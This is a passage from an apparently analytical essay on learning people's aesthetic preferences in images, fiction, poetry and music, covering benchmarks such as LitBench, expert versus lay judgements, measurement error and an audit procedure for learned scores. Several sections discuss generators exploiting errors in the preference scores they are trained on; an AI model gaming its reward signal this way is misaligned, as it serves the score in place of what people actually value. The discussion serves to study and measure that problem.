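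A more fundamental remedy is to stop averaging raters' preferences, and instead record who cast each vote, train the model to predict each rater's choices separately, and generate for the person asking. In the harbour example, people who like bright pictures would get bright ones, and variety would return, but between users. Recruiting better raters, or a more representative panel, only changes whose average preferences the generator is trained to satisfy.

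The potential gain grows with the number of pictures to choose from. In the assumed case for abstract art, three-quarters of stable taste is private, so a picture's general appeal correlates at 0.5 with one person's stable taste. If a perfect population score chose the best of 100 pictures, that person would get one about 1.25 standard deviations above average by their own standards. A perfect model of their taste would reach 2.5. With only ten pictures, it would reach 1.5, which is still better than the population score does with 100.

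Real personal models fall far short of this. If the normal model held, adding 100 of a person's own ratings to Jadhav and colleagues' model for artworks would raise its top pick from 100 pictures from roughly 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations above her average rating. A generator trained hard on her personal score could also exploit the score's errors, and a model fitted to 100 ratings probably has many. Only new judgements from her could correct those errors, and she would have to keep rating pictures as the generator's output changed.

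## Writing and music

Taste in writing and music might be harder to learn from quick judgements than taste in pictures. People can judge a picture in a few seconds, but a story or a song takes minutes, and its ending can change how good the beginning seems. Much of a story's value also lies in what it means.

### Learning from upvotes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained preference models on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short story and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more upvotes in each pair counted as the preferred one.

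A story posted early has longer to collect upvotes, so the team kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. In 65% of these pairs the preferred story was also the longer one, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred. These steps mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on pairs that ignored posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy, and one trained without the length correction levelled off at 70%, although each had at least nine times as many pairs.

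The final dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The table gives accuracy on the test pairs, including results that *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports for other models.

| Judge | Picked the story with more upvotes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Language model trained on LitBench to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
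| The same, trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 70% |
| Three small open language models | 58–66% |
| Six open reward models, tested by Li and colleagues | 57–70% |
| Li and colleagues' own larger model | 70% |

Li and colleagues trained their model on 60,000 pairs, some of them from LitBench. They used written critiques of 12,000 pairs from another dataset to reward the model for giving good reasons as well as making the right choice. The full method reached 69.6% accuracy on LitBench. Without the reward for good reasons, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so the critiques seem to help with fiction. But a simpler training method that used only the choices nearly matched the full method, at 69.3%.

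Fein and colleagues also tested their Bradley-Terry model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, apparently 64 for each, and the model was used to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. The researchers conclude that the model works on new AI-written stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, but the preference is very weak for stories from opposite ends of a ranking. Under the normal model used earlier, the best and worst of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart in score. A preference of 57 or 58% then implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the score and one person's ratings, so the Bradley-Terry model would be right on about 52% of random pairs of these stories.

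Stories that one generator writes for the same prompt probably differ less in quality than stories by different people, which would explain part of the fall from 78%. But comparisons between one generator's stories are the ones that matter when a developer trains a generator on the score.

Upvotes also reflect one forum's taste. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humour. They note that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

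### Tests without the easy clues

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a harder test, which excludes answers with bad grammar, factual errors or obvious departures from the prompt. The test has 1,800 pairs of AI-written pieces in English and Chinese, which trained annotators scored for creativity. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%.

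One model, which reasons in words before it chooses, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper infers that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning. But reasoning alone cannot explain that model's scores, because two related models that also reason first scored only 50% to 63%. In LitBench, training a model to explain its choices made it less accurate.

The averages may also be somewhat unreliable. Two reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The pairs are supposed to match in length, but the lengths of the preferred English pieces vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so a model may still get some answers right by using length.

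*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models picked the best of four stories, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and the paper's own model reached 75.0%. Four dedicated reward models scored below 25%. The right answers usually began as a majority vote among four language models, which people then checked. People ranked the stories themselves only when those models strongly disagreed. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with other language models.

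Their training data has a similar weakness. Only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 pairs are two human-written stories ranked by readership. Another 30,000 match a human-written story with a version that a language model rewrote, often to make one aspect, such as the ending, worse. A language model chose the winner in more than half of all the pairs.

### The poetry study of 2024

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets. According to the publisher's press release, *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed whether a human or an AI had written them. They guessed "human" more often for the AI poems than for the poets' work.

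In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion and rhythm. Nature Asia reports that people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of these qualities than people who believed it was by a person, regardless of the actual author. People who had no information about authorship rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of human poems for incoherence.

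Davis (2024) gives his own verdict in the title of *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His verdict counts against treating the ratings as a measure of quality, but it doesn't contradict them, because people can like a bad poem.

Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* points out that rhyme is easy to recognise and could have raised ChatGPT's ratings relative to the human poets'. This is a good objection to the claim that readers preferred AI poetry as such, and researchers could test it by matching the poems for rhyme. But liking rhyme would still be part of these readers' taste, and a preference model trained on their ratings would learn it. In Cambridge Writing Centre's *AI Poetry Study* (2024), Jon Stone says far more testing would be needed to show that AI could replace human poets.

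Experts and language models can disagree about poetry too. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compares language-model judges with two scholars on 150 AI-written poems in the Tang style. The models' and scholars' scores correlated at only about 0.3 for relevance to the theme and authenticity of language. The scholars noticed that one generator broke the rules of metre, but the language models did not penalise it.

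Human judges can agree closely when they score separate qualities. In the evaluation of *Shaer* (2026), a system that writes Arabic poetry, three annotators' agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.90 for coherence and about 0.75 for meaning, fluency and poetic quality. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, this measure doesn't rise just because researchers add raters, but it tends to be higher when the poems differ widely in quality, as they may when they come from competing systems.

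### Experts and lay readers on the same passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly tested whether experts and lay readers disagree about the same text, which none of the studies above shows. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words, with three writers imitating each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

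The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three of the expert writers and 19 to 21 college-educated lay readers, drawn from a pool of 516, then compared each pair of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The experts never judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

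The researchers report the results as odds ratios. For writing quality, the experts' ratio was 0.13 before fine-tuning and 1.87 after. Judging by the probabilities reported with some of them, these ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not the 12% it would mean as ordinary odds. The table uses this conversion for the prompted models. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

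| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted | Chose AI, fine-tuned | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Lay readers, quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Lay readers, style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written, with a gap of 30 percentage points. Afterwards, both preferred the AI passages, and the gap narrowed to 12 points, mainly because the experts had switched their preference. The remaining gap is still far too large to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30.

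*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with a smaller lay panel. It reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning, while the table implies 73%. The first figure is higher because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which exaggerates a lead.

The experts seem to have objected to recognisable AI habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before the models were fine-tuned, experts were much less likely to choose passages with high detector scores, while lay readers didn't penalise them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among experts, so most of it remains unexplained.

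Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that the two groups gave different reasons for their preferences. Lay readers mostly praised flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A lay reader who wants a passage to be easy to follow and an expert who wants a distinctive voice may both judge carefully and still choose different passages.

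If kappa counts each choice as "human" or "AI", pairs of lay readers chose the same passage for quality in about 55% of cases before the AI was fine-tuned. Pairs of experts did so in about 77%, compared with 58% for graphic designers judging posters. After fine-tuning, the experts agreed more about quality, but their choices split 58 to 42 between AI and human passages, so they must have agreed about particular passages rather than just recognising the AI. This fits Hume's view that practised judges converge, but the experts had trained in similar programmes and may have learned the same conventions there.

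Pooling all the votes would hide the experts' judgment. With 19 lay readers and three experts per pair, the prompted AI passages would win about 53% of the votes on quality, even though experts rejected them by nearly three to one. LitBench's upvotes probably have the same problem, since they don't identify expert voters.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that developers could sometimes tell general readers from experts without asking about their background. It models each reader's preferences using measurable features of the texts, then groups readers by which features matter most to them. General readers mostly fell into one group and critics and other experts into the other, with literature students spread across both. But the readers came from different datasets with different texts, so the groups could partly reflect which texts they read.

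A few weeks after the evaluations, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers, who learned that they had preferred some AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its aesthetic quality. Learning that AI had written the passages changed what the writers thought good writing was, but not the blind choices the researchers had already recorded.

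The experiment used models from 2024, so the gap may have changed since. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages, a result close to that of lay readers for prompted models. Neither test covers a whole book, and someone who enjoys 450 words of an imitation may still give up after 50 pages.

### What listeners rate

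Music datasets often include ratings of several qualities for each recording. Annotators for *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025) scored production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness for making other content. According to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), the collection includes 1,000 music samples with ten raters each. Raters qualified only if their scores for production quality and complexity correlated with experts' scores at more than 0.7. Because the screening used the two more objective traits, it didn't directly exclude people for enjoying different music, as a test of overall preference would have.

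A model trained on such data takes a recording and predicts each average rating. Separate scores are more informative than one total, because a clean recording of a dull tune could get the same total as a poor recording of a lovely one.

*SongEval* (2025) uses full-length songs instead of samples. Raters score each song's coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, structure and overall musicality. The dataset has 2,399 songs rated by 16 experts, according to *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026). Most of the songs are AI-generated, so a model could learn to detect the faults of particular generators without learning much about what makes a good human song better than an average one. The 2026 paper also uses 1,569 mostly human-made songs, but only four experts rated them.

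*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) tests for this problem with songs from six generators that don't appear in the training data. It also includes songs flawed in only one trait, such as a memorable song that lacks coherence. A model that gives every trait nearly the same score will fail on those songs.

*MusicRL* (2024) is an early example of training a music generator on such scores. One version learned from automatic measures of sound quality and of how well the music matched the text prompt, and listeners preferred its music to the original generator's 83% of the time. Another learned from a reward model fitted to users' choices, and listeners preferred it to the original 74% of the time. A version trained on both beat each alternative more than 62% of the time, so the users' choices apparently added something the automatic measures lacked.

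*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that text match and audio quality explain only part of what listeners prefer, and treats this as a sign of how subjective music is. That doesn't follow, because the rest could come from musical quality that most listeners recognise.

The win rates don't show how far listeners agree. An 83% win rate could mean that 83% of listeners prefer the new version of every piece, in which case two listeners will agree about 72% of the time. It could also mean that every listener prefers the new version of the same 83% of pieces and the old version of the rest, in which case they will always agree. The most relevant figures on agreement come from the earlier study of voices, where the private shares and the noise imply that two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.1 to 0.2. Full songs differ in many more ways than trained voices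 performing the same melodies, so agreement about songs may well be higher.

Even a model that closely predicts ratings of a clip would miss much of the song, because a short clip can't show whether a chorus is welcome when it returns or whether a slow opening makes what follows better. Suppose clip ratings correlate at 0.6 with ratings of the whole song, and a model's scores correlate at 0.9 with the clip ratings. If the errors are unrelated, the model's scores correlate with ratings of the whole song at 0.54. Using full-length songs solves this problem, but people play the songs they love many times, and a rating after the first hearing may not predict a rating after the tenth. Someone who has just heard a song can also only guess how memorable it is, so a better test of that would ask her to recall it a week later.

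*Music Arena* (2025) describes a live site where people compare music from different generators. The site records their votes, written comments and listening behaviour, so researchers could check, for example, whether people who listened for longer made different choices. To learn how liking changes, they would also need the same people to vote on the same music on later days.

### Comparing images, writing and music

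| | Images | Writing | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 76.5% for HPSv3's annotators ("convergence"); 58% for pairs of designers | Kappa of 0.41–0.67 for experts and 0.08–0.26 for lay readers (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Correlations of roughly 0.1–0.2, implied by the voice study |
| Human judgements available | About 5 million votes (Ban and colleagues) | 43,827 training pairs based on upvotes (Fein and colleagues) | 2,399 songs with expert ratings (*SongEval*) |
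| Result for a trained model | 76.9% of test pairs (HPSv3) | 78% of test pairs (Fein and colleagues) | New music preferred to the original's 74% of the time (*MusicRL*) |

The clearest difference is in the amount of data. The largest image dataset has about a hundred times as many comparisons as LitBench has training pairs, although each LitBench pair is based on many readers' votes. The music figure is a number of songs, each with several ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with either.

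The accuracies don't show that taste in fiction is as easy to predict as taste in images. Fein and colleagues removed pairs in which the upvotes differed by less than 25%, which are probably the hardest to predict. They also tested against a crowd's total votes, which are easier to predict than one reader's choice. StoryAlign's 75% is for picking the right story from four, which corresponds to about 88% on pairs if a model's errors follow a normal distribution. MusicRL's 74% measures how much listeners liked the trained generator's music, not how well the reward model predicted their choices.

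The agreement figures are also hard to compare. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, a simple percentage doesn't, and a correlation between ratings is on a third scale. All three also depend on how much the items differ. Experts may have agreed more about prose than designers did about posters because the human and AI passages differed more obviously than the posters, rather than because literary taste is more widely shared. To compare the domains fairly, researchers could ask the same people to judge pictures, stories and songs twice, using items that vary about equally in quality, and then test models trained on the same number of judgements in each domain.

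## Which parts of the gap can be measured

A learned score can differ from what people value in experience for five reasons. The developers may have asked too few judges. The model may predict those judges' answers badly, or predict them well but fail with other people or styles. A generator trained on the score may exploit its mistakes. The judgements themselves may misrepresent what people felt. Developers can measure the first four by collecting more judgements, but more judgements of the same kind can't reveal the fifth, because it is a difference between the judgements and what people felt.

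### Five sources of error

| Part of the gap | What causes it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Too few judges | More judges from the same population |
| Prediction error | The model mispredicts its own judges | Judgements held out of training |
| Transfer error | New judges or new styles | Judgements by new people, and of new styles |
| Optimisation error | Selecting or training for high scores | Fresh human judgements of works made by maximising the score |
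| Judgement and experience differ | People's reports don't match what they felt | No direct test |

Sampling error is the easiest part of the gap to reduce. If 70% of the public prefers one picture and 25 people vote on it, the recorded share will typically be about 9 percentage points off. Quadrupling the number of voters halves that error, but it doesn't correct the bias if the developer recruits them all from the same unrepresentative website.

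A report of prediction error should include the noise ceiling, because a model that matches 70% of held-out choices has almost no room to improve if the ceiling is 72%.

Transfer error can come from new judges or new styles. A developer can separate the two causes by changing one at a time, which Zhu and colleagues didn't do in their study of posters. New judges may also agree less with one another than the old ones did, so each group needs its own noise ceiling.

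Held-out accuracy can't replace a test of optimisation error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good results after training, and that combining several reward models reduces their blind spots without removing them. The test also needs human judges. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained generators to fill in missing parts of pictures, using preference pairs labelled by different reward models. The generator trained on HPSv2's labels scored higher than most of the others on public reward models. The researchers suspect that these models share HPSv2's biases, but HPSv2's labels may simply have been better, and another learned score couldn't show which explanation is right.

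### Correcting for unreliable judgements

Noise in people's ratings lowers their correlation with a score, even if the score is perfect. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score × reliability of judgement).

Reliability is the share of the variance that repeats, which researchers estimate by measuring the same works twice and correlating the results. A preference model gives the same picture the same score every time, so its reliability is 1.0. Suppose that people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.5, about the same as in the study of voices, and that the score correlates with a single rating at 0.45. Then

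0.45 / √(1.0 × 0.5) = 0.64.

The score therefore accounts for about 20% of the variance in the ratings, but about 40% of the variance in their stable part. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of protein levels in yeast, explains why the formula works. On average, random errors cancel in the covariance of two measurements, but they add to the variance of each. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the errors lower it.

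The corrected correlation depends on which reliability the researcher uses. Using the reliability of one person's repeated ratings gives the model's correlation with her stable judgement, including her private taste. Using the correlation between two people's ratings gives the model's correlation with shared taste. If the model's scores correlate at 0.45 with individual ratings, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, the corrected correlation with shared taste is 0.45 / √0.25 = 0.90. That figure is correct, but a developer who publishes only the 0.90 will make the model sound much better at predicting individuals' ratings than it is.

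The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the true values. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that errors common to both measurements can make the correlation too high or too low, and that a larger sample doesn't fix this. The estimate of reliability can also be too high, for example because people remember their first answers. If the true reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.71.

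Very noisy data make the correction erratic. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic levels of noise for such tests. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Ratings of pictures are usually less noisy than that, but a corrected figure still needs a margin of error.

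Repeated ratings would move the observed correlation from 0.45 towards 0.64. If each person rated every picture four times, the reliability of their average rating would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the correlation would rise to about 0.57. Adding more pictures would only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise.

None of this addresses the fifth part of the gap, because reliability reflects only errors that change from one occasion to the next. If a viewer marks down every picture she believes to be AI-made by the same amount each time, her second ratings will agree with her first, and the correction will treat the bias as part of her true judgement. The 0.64 is a correlation with the average rating she would give over many occasions.

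The remaining uncertainty can be enormous. If a score correlates with stable judgements at *a*, and stable judgements correlate with experience at *b*, the score's correlation with experience can lie anywhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.64 and *b* = 0.8, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.97. A model near the bottom of that range has mostly learned the biases in people's reports, while one near the top has learned qualities that move people but don't show up in their ratings. The value of *b* is a guess because nobody can observe it.

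### What choices leave undetermined

A researcher who distrusts ratings could ask better questions, time how long people look, or record their bodily and brain responses. Each of these is also a proxy for the experience, and researchers still need people's reports to interpret the bodily and brain responses. On the most pessimistic view, researchers can only compare proxies with other proxies, so they can never measure the fifth part of the gap.

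Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this argument a mathematical form. They divide a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, which is what she values, and a *planner*, which is the rule that turns her values into actions, mistakes included. If nothing restricts the planner, any values at all are compatible with any behaviour. Suppose a viewer always picks a muted picture of a harbour over a bright one:

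- She values the muted picture at 1 and the bright one at 0, and picks the one she values more.
- She values the muted picture at −1 and the bright one at 0, and picks the one she values less.

Both explanations predict every click, so collecting more clicks wouldn't show which is correct. Choosing the simpler one doesn't settle it either, because the second explanation differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the values and one on the rule, and a computer program needs hardly any more code to express it. An explanation in which the viewer values nothing and clicks "muted" by a fixed rule is also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people reject such explanations because they already share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong. Those assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone. The result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable"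 programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is complicated.

Errors in reports of aesthetic preference are often believable, although nobody seriously thinks that viewers pick the pictures they like less. A gap of 0.8 between two pictures' Bradley-Terry scores could come entirely from felt preference, or 0.3 could come from felt preference and 0.5 from one picture looking familiar. The votes would be identical in both cases, and Cutting's experiments make the second explanation plausible.

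Even when researchers know the rule that turns values into choices, the choices don't fully reveal the values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what an unlimited amount of different kinds of data would reveal. Error-free choices reveal little more than the order of the options. Noisy choices can reveal more, because if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the values are. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. Otherwise, a slight but consistent preference can look like a strong one.

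Whether the missing information matters depends on how a developer uses the score. Knowing the order of people's preferences is enough to pick the best of three finished pictures. But suppose the developer must choose between a generator that always makes a decent picture and one that makes a superb picture half the time and a dull one the other half. That choice also depends on how much better people find one picture than another. Researchers could ask people to choose between such gambles, which Skalse and colleagues show would reveal the relative sizes of these differences.

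Mistakes about the rule itself may be worse. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse how far people can depart from the standard models of choice before conclusions about their values fail. Their later work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar worst case, but in its experiments the errors fell consistently as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. So experiments on how labels, familiarity and wording affect people's reports should still help, though they can't guarantee a correct answer.

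### Measures with different errors

Psychologists face the same difficulty with personality traits, which they can't observe directly. They ask about *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A good measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and only weakly with measures of different things (discriminant validity).

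AI researchers often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes a similar problem in studies of AI models' preferences, where researchers have used four kinds of test but checked each only against itself.

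For aesthetic experience, researchers could combine at least four measures with different weaknesses:

- **Repeat viewing.** People can return to a picture when nobody asks them to, though habit also brings them back.
- **Choices with a cost.** A participant might choose between a print and ten dollars. Her income and the colour of her walls will affect the answer.
- **Later endorsement.** A month afterwards, researchers can ask whether she is glad she spent time with the picture. Poor memory and a wish to seem cultured can distort her reply.
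- **Bodily response.** Chills and changes in heart rate are hard to fake, though they have other causes too.

When measures like these agree, a weakness in any one of them can't easily explain the agreement. Suppose researchers collect ratings, costly choices and later endorsements for the same pictures. Ratings correlate at 0.48 with costly choices and at 0.40 with endorsements, and costly choices correlate at 0.30 with endorsements. If the errors in the three measures are unrelated, the measures share one common cause, which correlates at 0.8 with ratings, 0.6 with costly choices and 0.5 with endorsements. Multiplying the figures for any two measures gives the observed correlation between them. The table compares two preference models whose scores look equally good on ratings.

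| Measure | Correlation with the common cause | Correlation with score A | Correlation with score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after viewing | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Costly choice | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Endorsement a month later | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Score A's results on all three measures are consistent with a correlation of 0.64 with the common cause. Score B's ratings also imply a correlation of 0.64, but its results imply only 0.17 for the costly choices and 0.10 for the endorsements, so it has probably learned something specific to ratings. A developer who collected only ratings couldn't tell the two scores apart.

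A score should also lose credibility if it follows some other quality more closely than the one it is named for. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a study of students learning to use AI, shows how to test for this. Three automated graders each marked three skills. Grades for the same skill from different graders correlated at 0.49 on average, while grades for different skills correlated at only 0.08 within one grader and 0.06 across graders. If a preference model's score correlated at 0.6 with ratings of polish but at 0.2 with every measure of being moved, it would be better to call it a polish score. Optimising pictures for the score provides another test. If people rate the optimised pictures higher but return to them less and regret choosing them, the training has probably improved the ratings without improving the experience.

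However, the common cause may not be aesthetic experience. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results mostly recovered model size. Similarly, a painter's fame could be the common cause in art, since it can raise ratings, prices and return visits together. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure fame and familiarity separately, or choose pictures that don't differ in either.

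Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data with different ambiguities leaves fewer possible answers than using either alone, though most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities. Extra measures can therefore narrow the range of believable answers, by an amount that depends on which measures we assume have unrelated errors. This is a reason to reject the view that all proxies are equally uninformative, although no combination of them measures the experience directly.

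### TasteBench and its limits

TasteBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues at the company Chance AI, shows how much of this a careful design can cover. It counts the majority choice of its experts as the right answer. Likes, clicks and other signs of popularity may be used to train a model, but never to test it.

Wu and colleagues describe this protocol and report pilot results. Five models each judged 250 pairs, with the sides now balanced. All five were correct on all 170 pairs about books, brands and technical work. On the 80 visual pairs, their accuracy ranged from 84% to 91%, a difference of six answers between the worst and best models.

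The scores are high because the pairs were easy. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250 pairs, and on all 225 pairs where the builders had intended one item to be better, the experts chose that item. Wu and colleagues say that a category in which every model scores 100% is unmeasured, and they plan harder pairs. Their rule for excluding disputed pairs also needs changing. It requires 60% agreement, but when three people choose between two items, at least two will always agree, so the rule can't exclude anything.

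If the experts disagree with the crowd, the ban on popularity prevents a model from passing just by predicting clicks. Wu and colleagues haven't tested whether the experts do disagree. They planned to run models trained on popularity as a comparison, but the pilot included none. If such a model also scored 95%, the benchmark couldn't distinguish craft from popularity on these pairs. TasteBench currently measures prediction error on easy examples and doesn't test optimisation or experience.

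In *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), 194 professionals made 4,075 blind comparisons of websites and apps built by ten AI tools. They saw each pair side by side in random order and chose the project they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The best tool won 67.5% of its comparisons and the worst won 38.9%, so the test does distinguish between the tools. The question was deliberately about professional standards instead of personal taste, which makes the answers easier to interpret but less closely tied to what anyone enjoys. The procedure also avoids showing an expert the same pair twice, so the votes provide little evidence of how consistent each expert is.

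### Fixed tests and changing taste

In *Is There a Human-Centered AI Art?*, Goree objects to scoring aesthetic models against a fixed set of ratings. He calls it "completely backwards", because people's preferences are much less stable than the programs that model them. A model that matches last year's ratings perfectly can still be wrong about what people like today.

His alternative is to let people judge the model. He built a camera app with no shutter button, which takes a photograph only when an aesthetic model gives the scene a high score. Users found it annoying, but they worked out which scenes each model scored highly and described its limits in detail. Because they chose where to point the camera, they could find failures that no test set contained.

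The app is a good way to discover transfer errors, but a poor replacement for measurement. Goree found that users thought a model was working when they could understand its choices. A model that photographed anything red would be easy to understand but would have poor taste. Users' opinions of a model are also judgements that can change.

Instability in people's ratings is a good reason to replace test sets regularly, and repeated ratings from different months would show how often to replace them. Old votes remain useful if people's underlying taste hardly changes in a year, but if it changes a lot, a developer should report the date of the votes along with the model's accuracy.

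### An audit of a learned score

A developer who wants to know how far to trust a score could work through these steps in order:

1. **Define the target.** Write down whose experience the score should represent and which quality it should measure, such as how moved people are. Measure related qualities, such as polish and match to the prompt, separately.
2. **Collect the judgements.** Sample works at random from those the score will be used on. Put the items in random order and remove clues from filenames. Get several people to judge each pair, have each person repeat some pairs after a week or more, and keep every vote with an anonymous identifier for the voter.
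3. **Check for shortcuts.** Test rules such as "always choose the left one", "choose the brighter one" and "choose the more popular one". If a rule does well, report its result beside the model's.
4. **Measure sampling and prediction error.** Compare results from two random halves of the judges. Then test the score on held-out judgements, and report its accuracy with the noise ceiling, the raw and corrected correlations, and their margins of error.
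5. **Measure transfer error.** Test new judges on familiar styles, familiar judges on new styles, and new judges on new styles. Report each group's result separately, with the agreement among its own judges.
6. **Measure optimisation error.** Train or select for the score at several strengths. At each strength, ask people who supplied no training votes to compare the results with the original generator's, without knowing which is which. With 400 independent votes, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Plot the human preference against the score, and stop where it levels off.
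7. **Look for a difference between judgement and experience.** Offer some of the same people costly choices, record which works they return to, and ask a month later which they are glad to have seen. Include optimised works. Decide beforehand which pattern would count against the score, and publish the result even if that pattern appears.
8. **Report what the score has been tested for.** State who judged, what they judged, the exact question and the date. If the developer skipped step 7, call the result a prediction of people's choices, and repeat the audit when the generator, the audience or the use changes.

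## What aesthetics shows about preference learning in general

Chatbot developers train their models on people's comparisons, much as developers of image generators do, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both kinds of model can exploit errors in their scores, and in both cases raters' choices are incomplete evidence of what they value. Other lessons carry over only partly, because people can ignore a bad picture more easily than bad medical advice.

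### One score for people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell asked what a model learns when it gives each option a single score but people's choices depend on something the dataset leaves out. This *hidden context* might be the person choosing, their mood or the instructions they followed. They proved that the standard Bradley-Terry method then ranks options by *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an option wins against all the others, which is named after a voting rule that gives the same ranking. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

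Suppose 60% of people prefer picture A to picture B by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer B by 4 units. Everyone chooses the picture they value more and nobody clicks by mistake. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it above B. But the average difference in value between A and B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0,

so B is better by a full unit per person. If B's supporters preferred it by 400 units, the votes would be exactly the same.

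The Borda count can also be calculated by replacing the value each person gives a picture with the share of other pictures she likes less, then averaging over everyone. This loses the intensity of her preference, because a picture she prefers to 90% of the others counts as 0.9 whether it overwhelms her or she only slightly prefers it.

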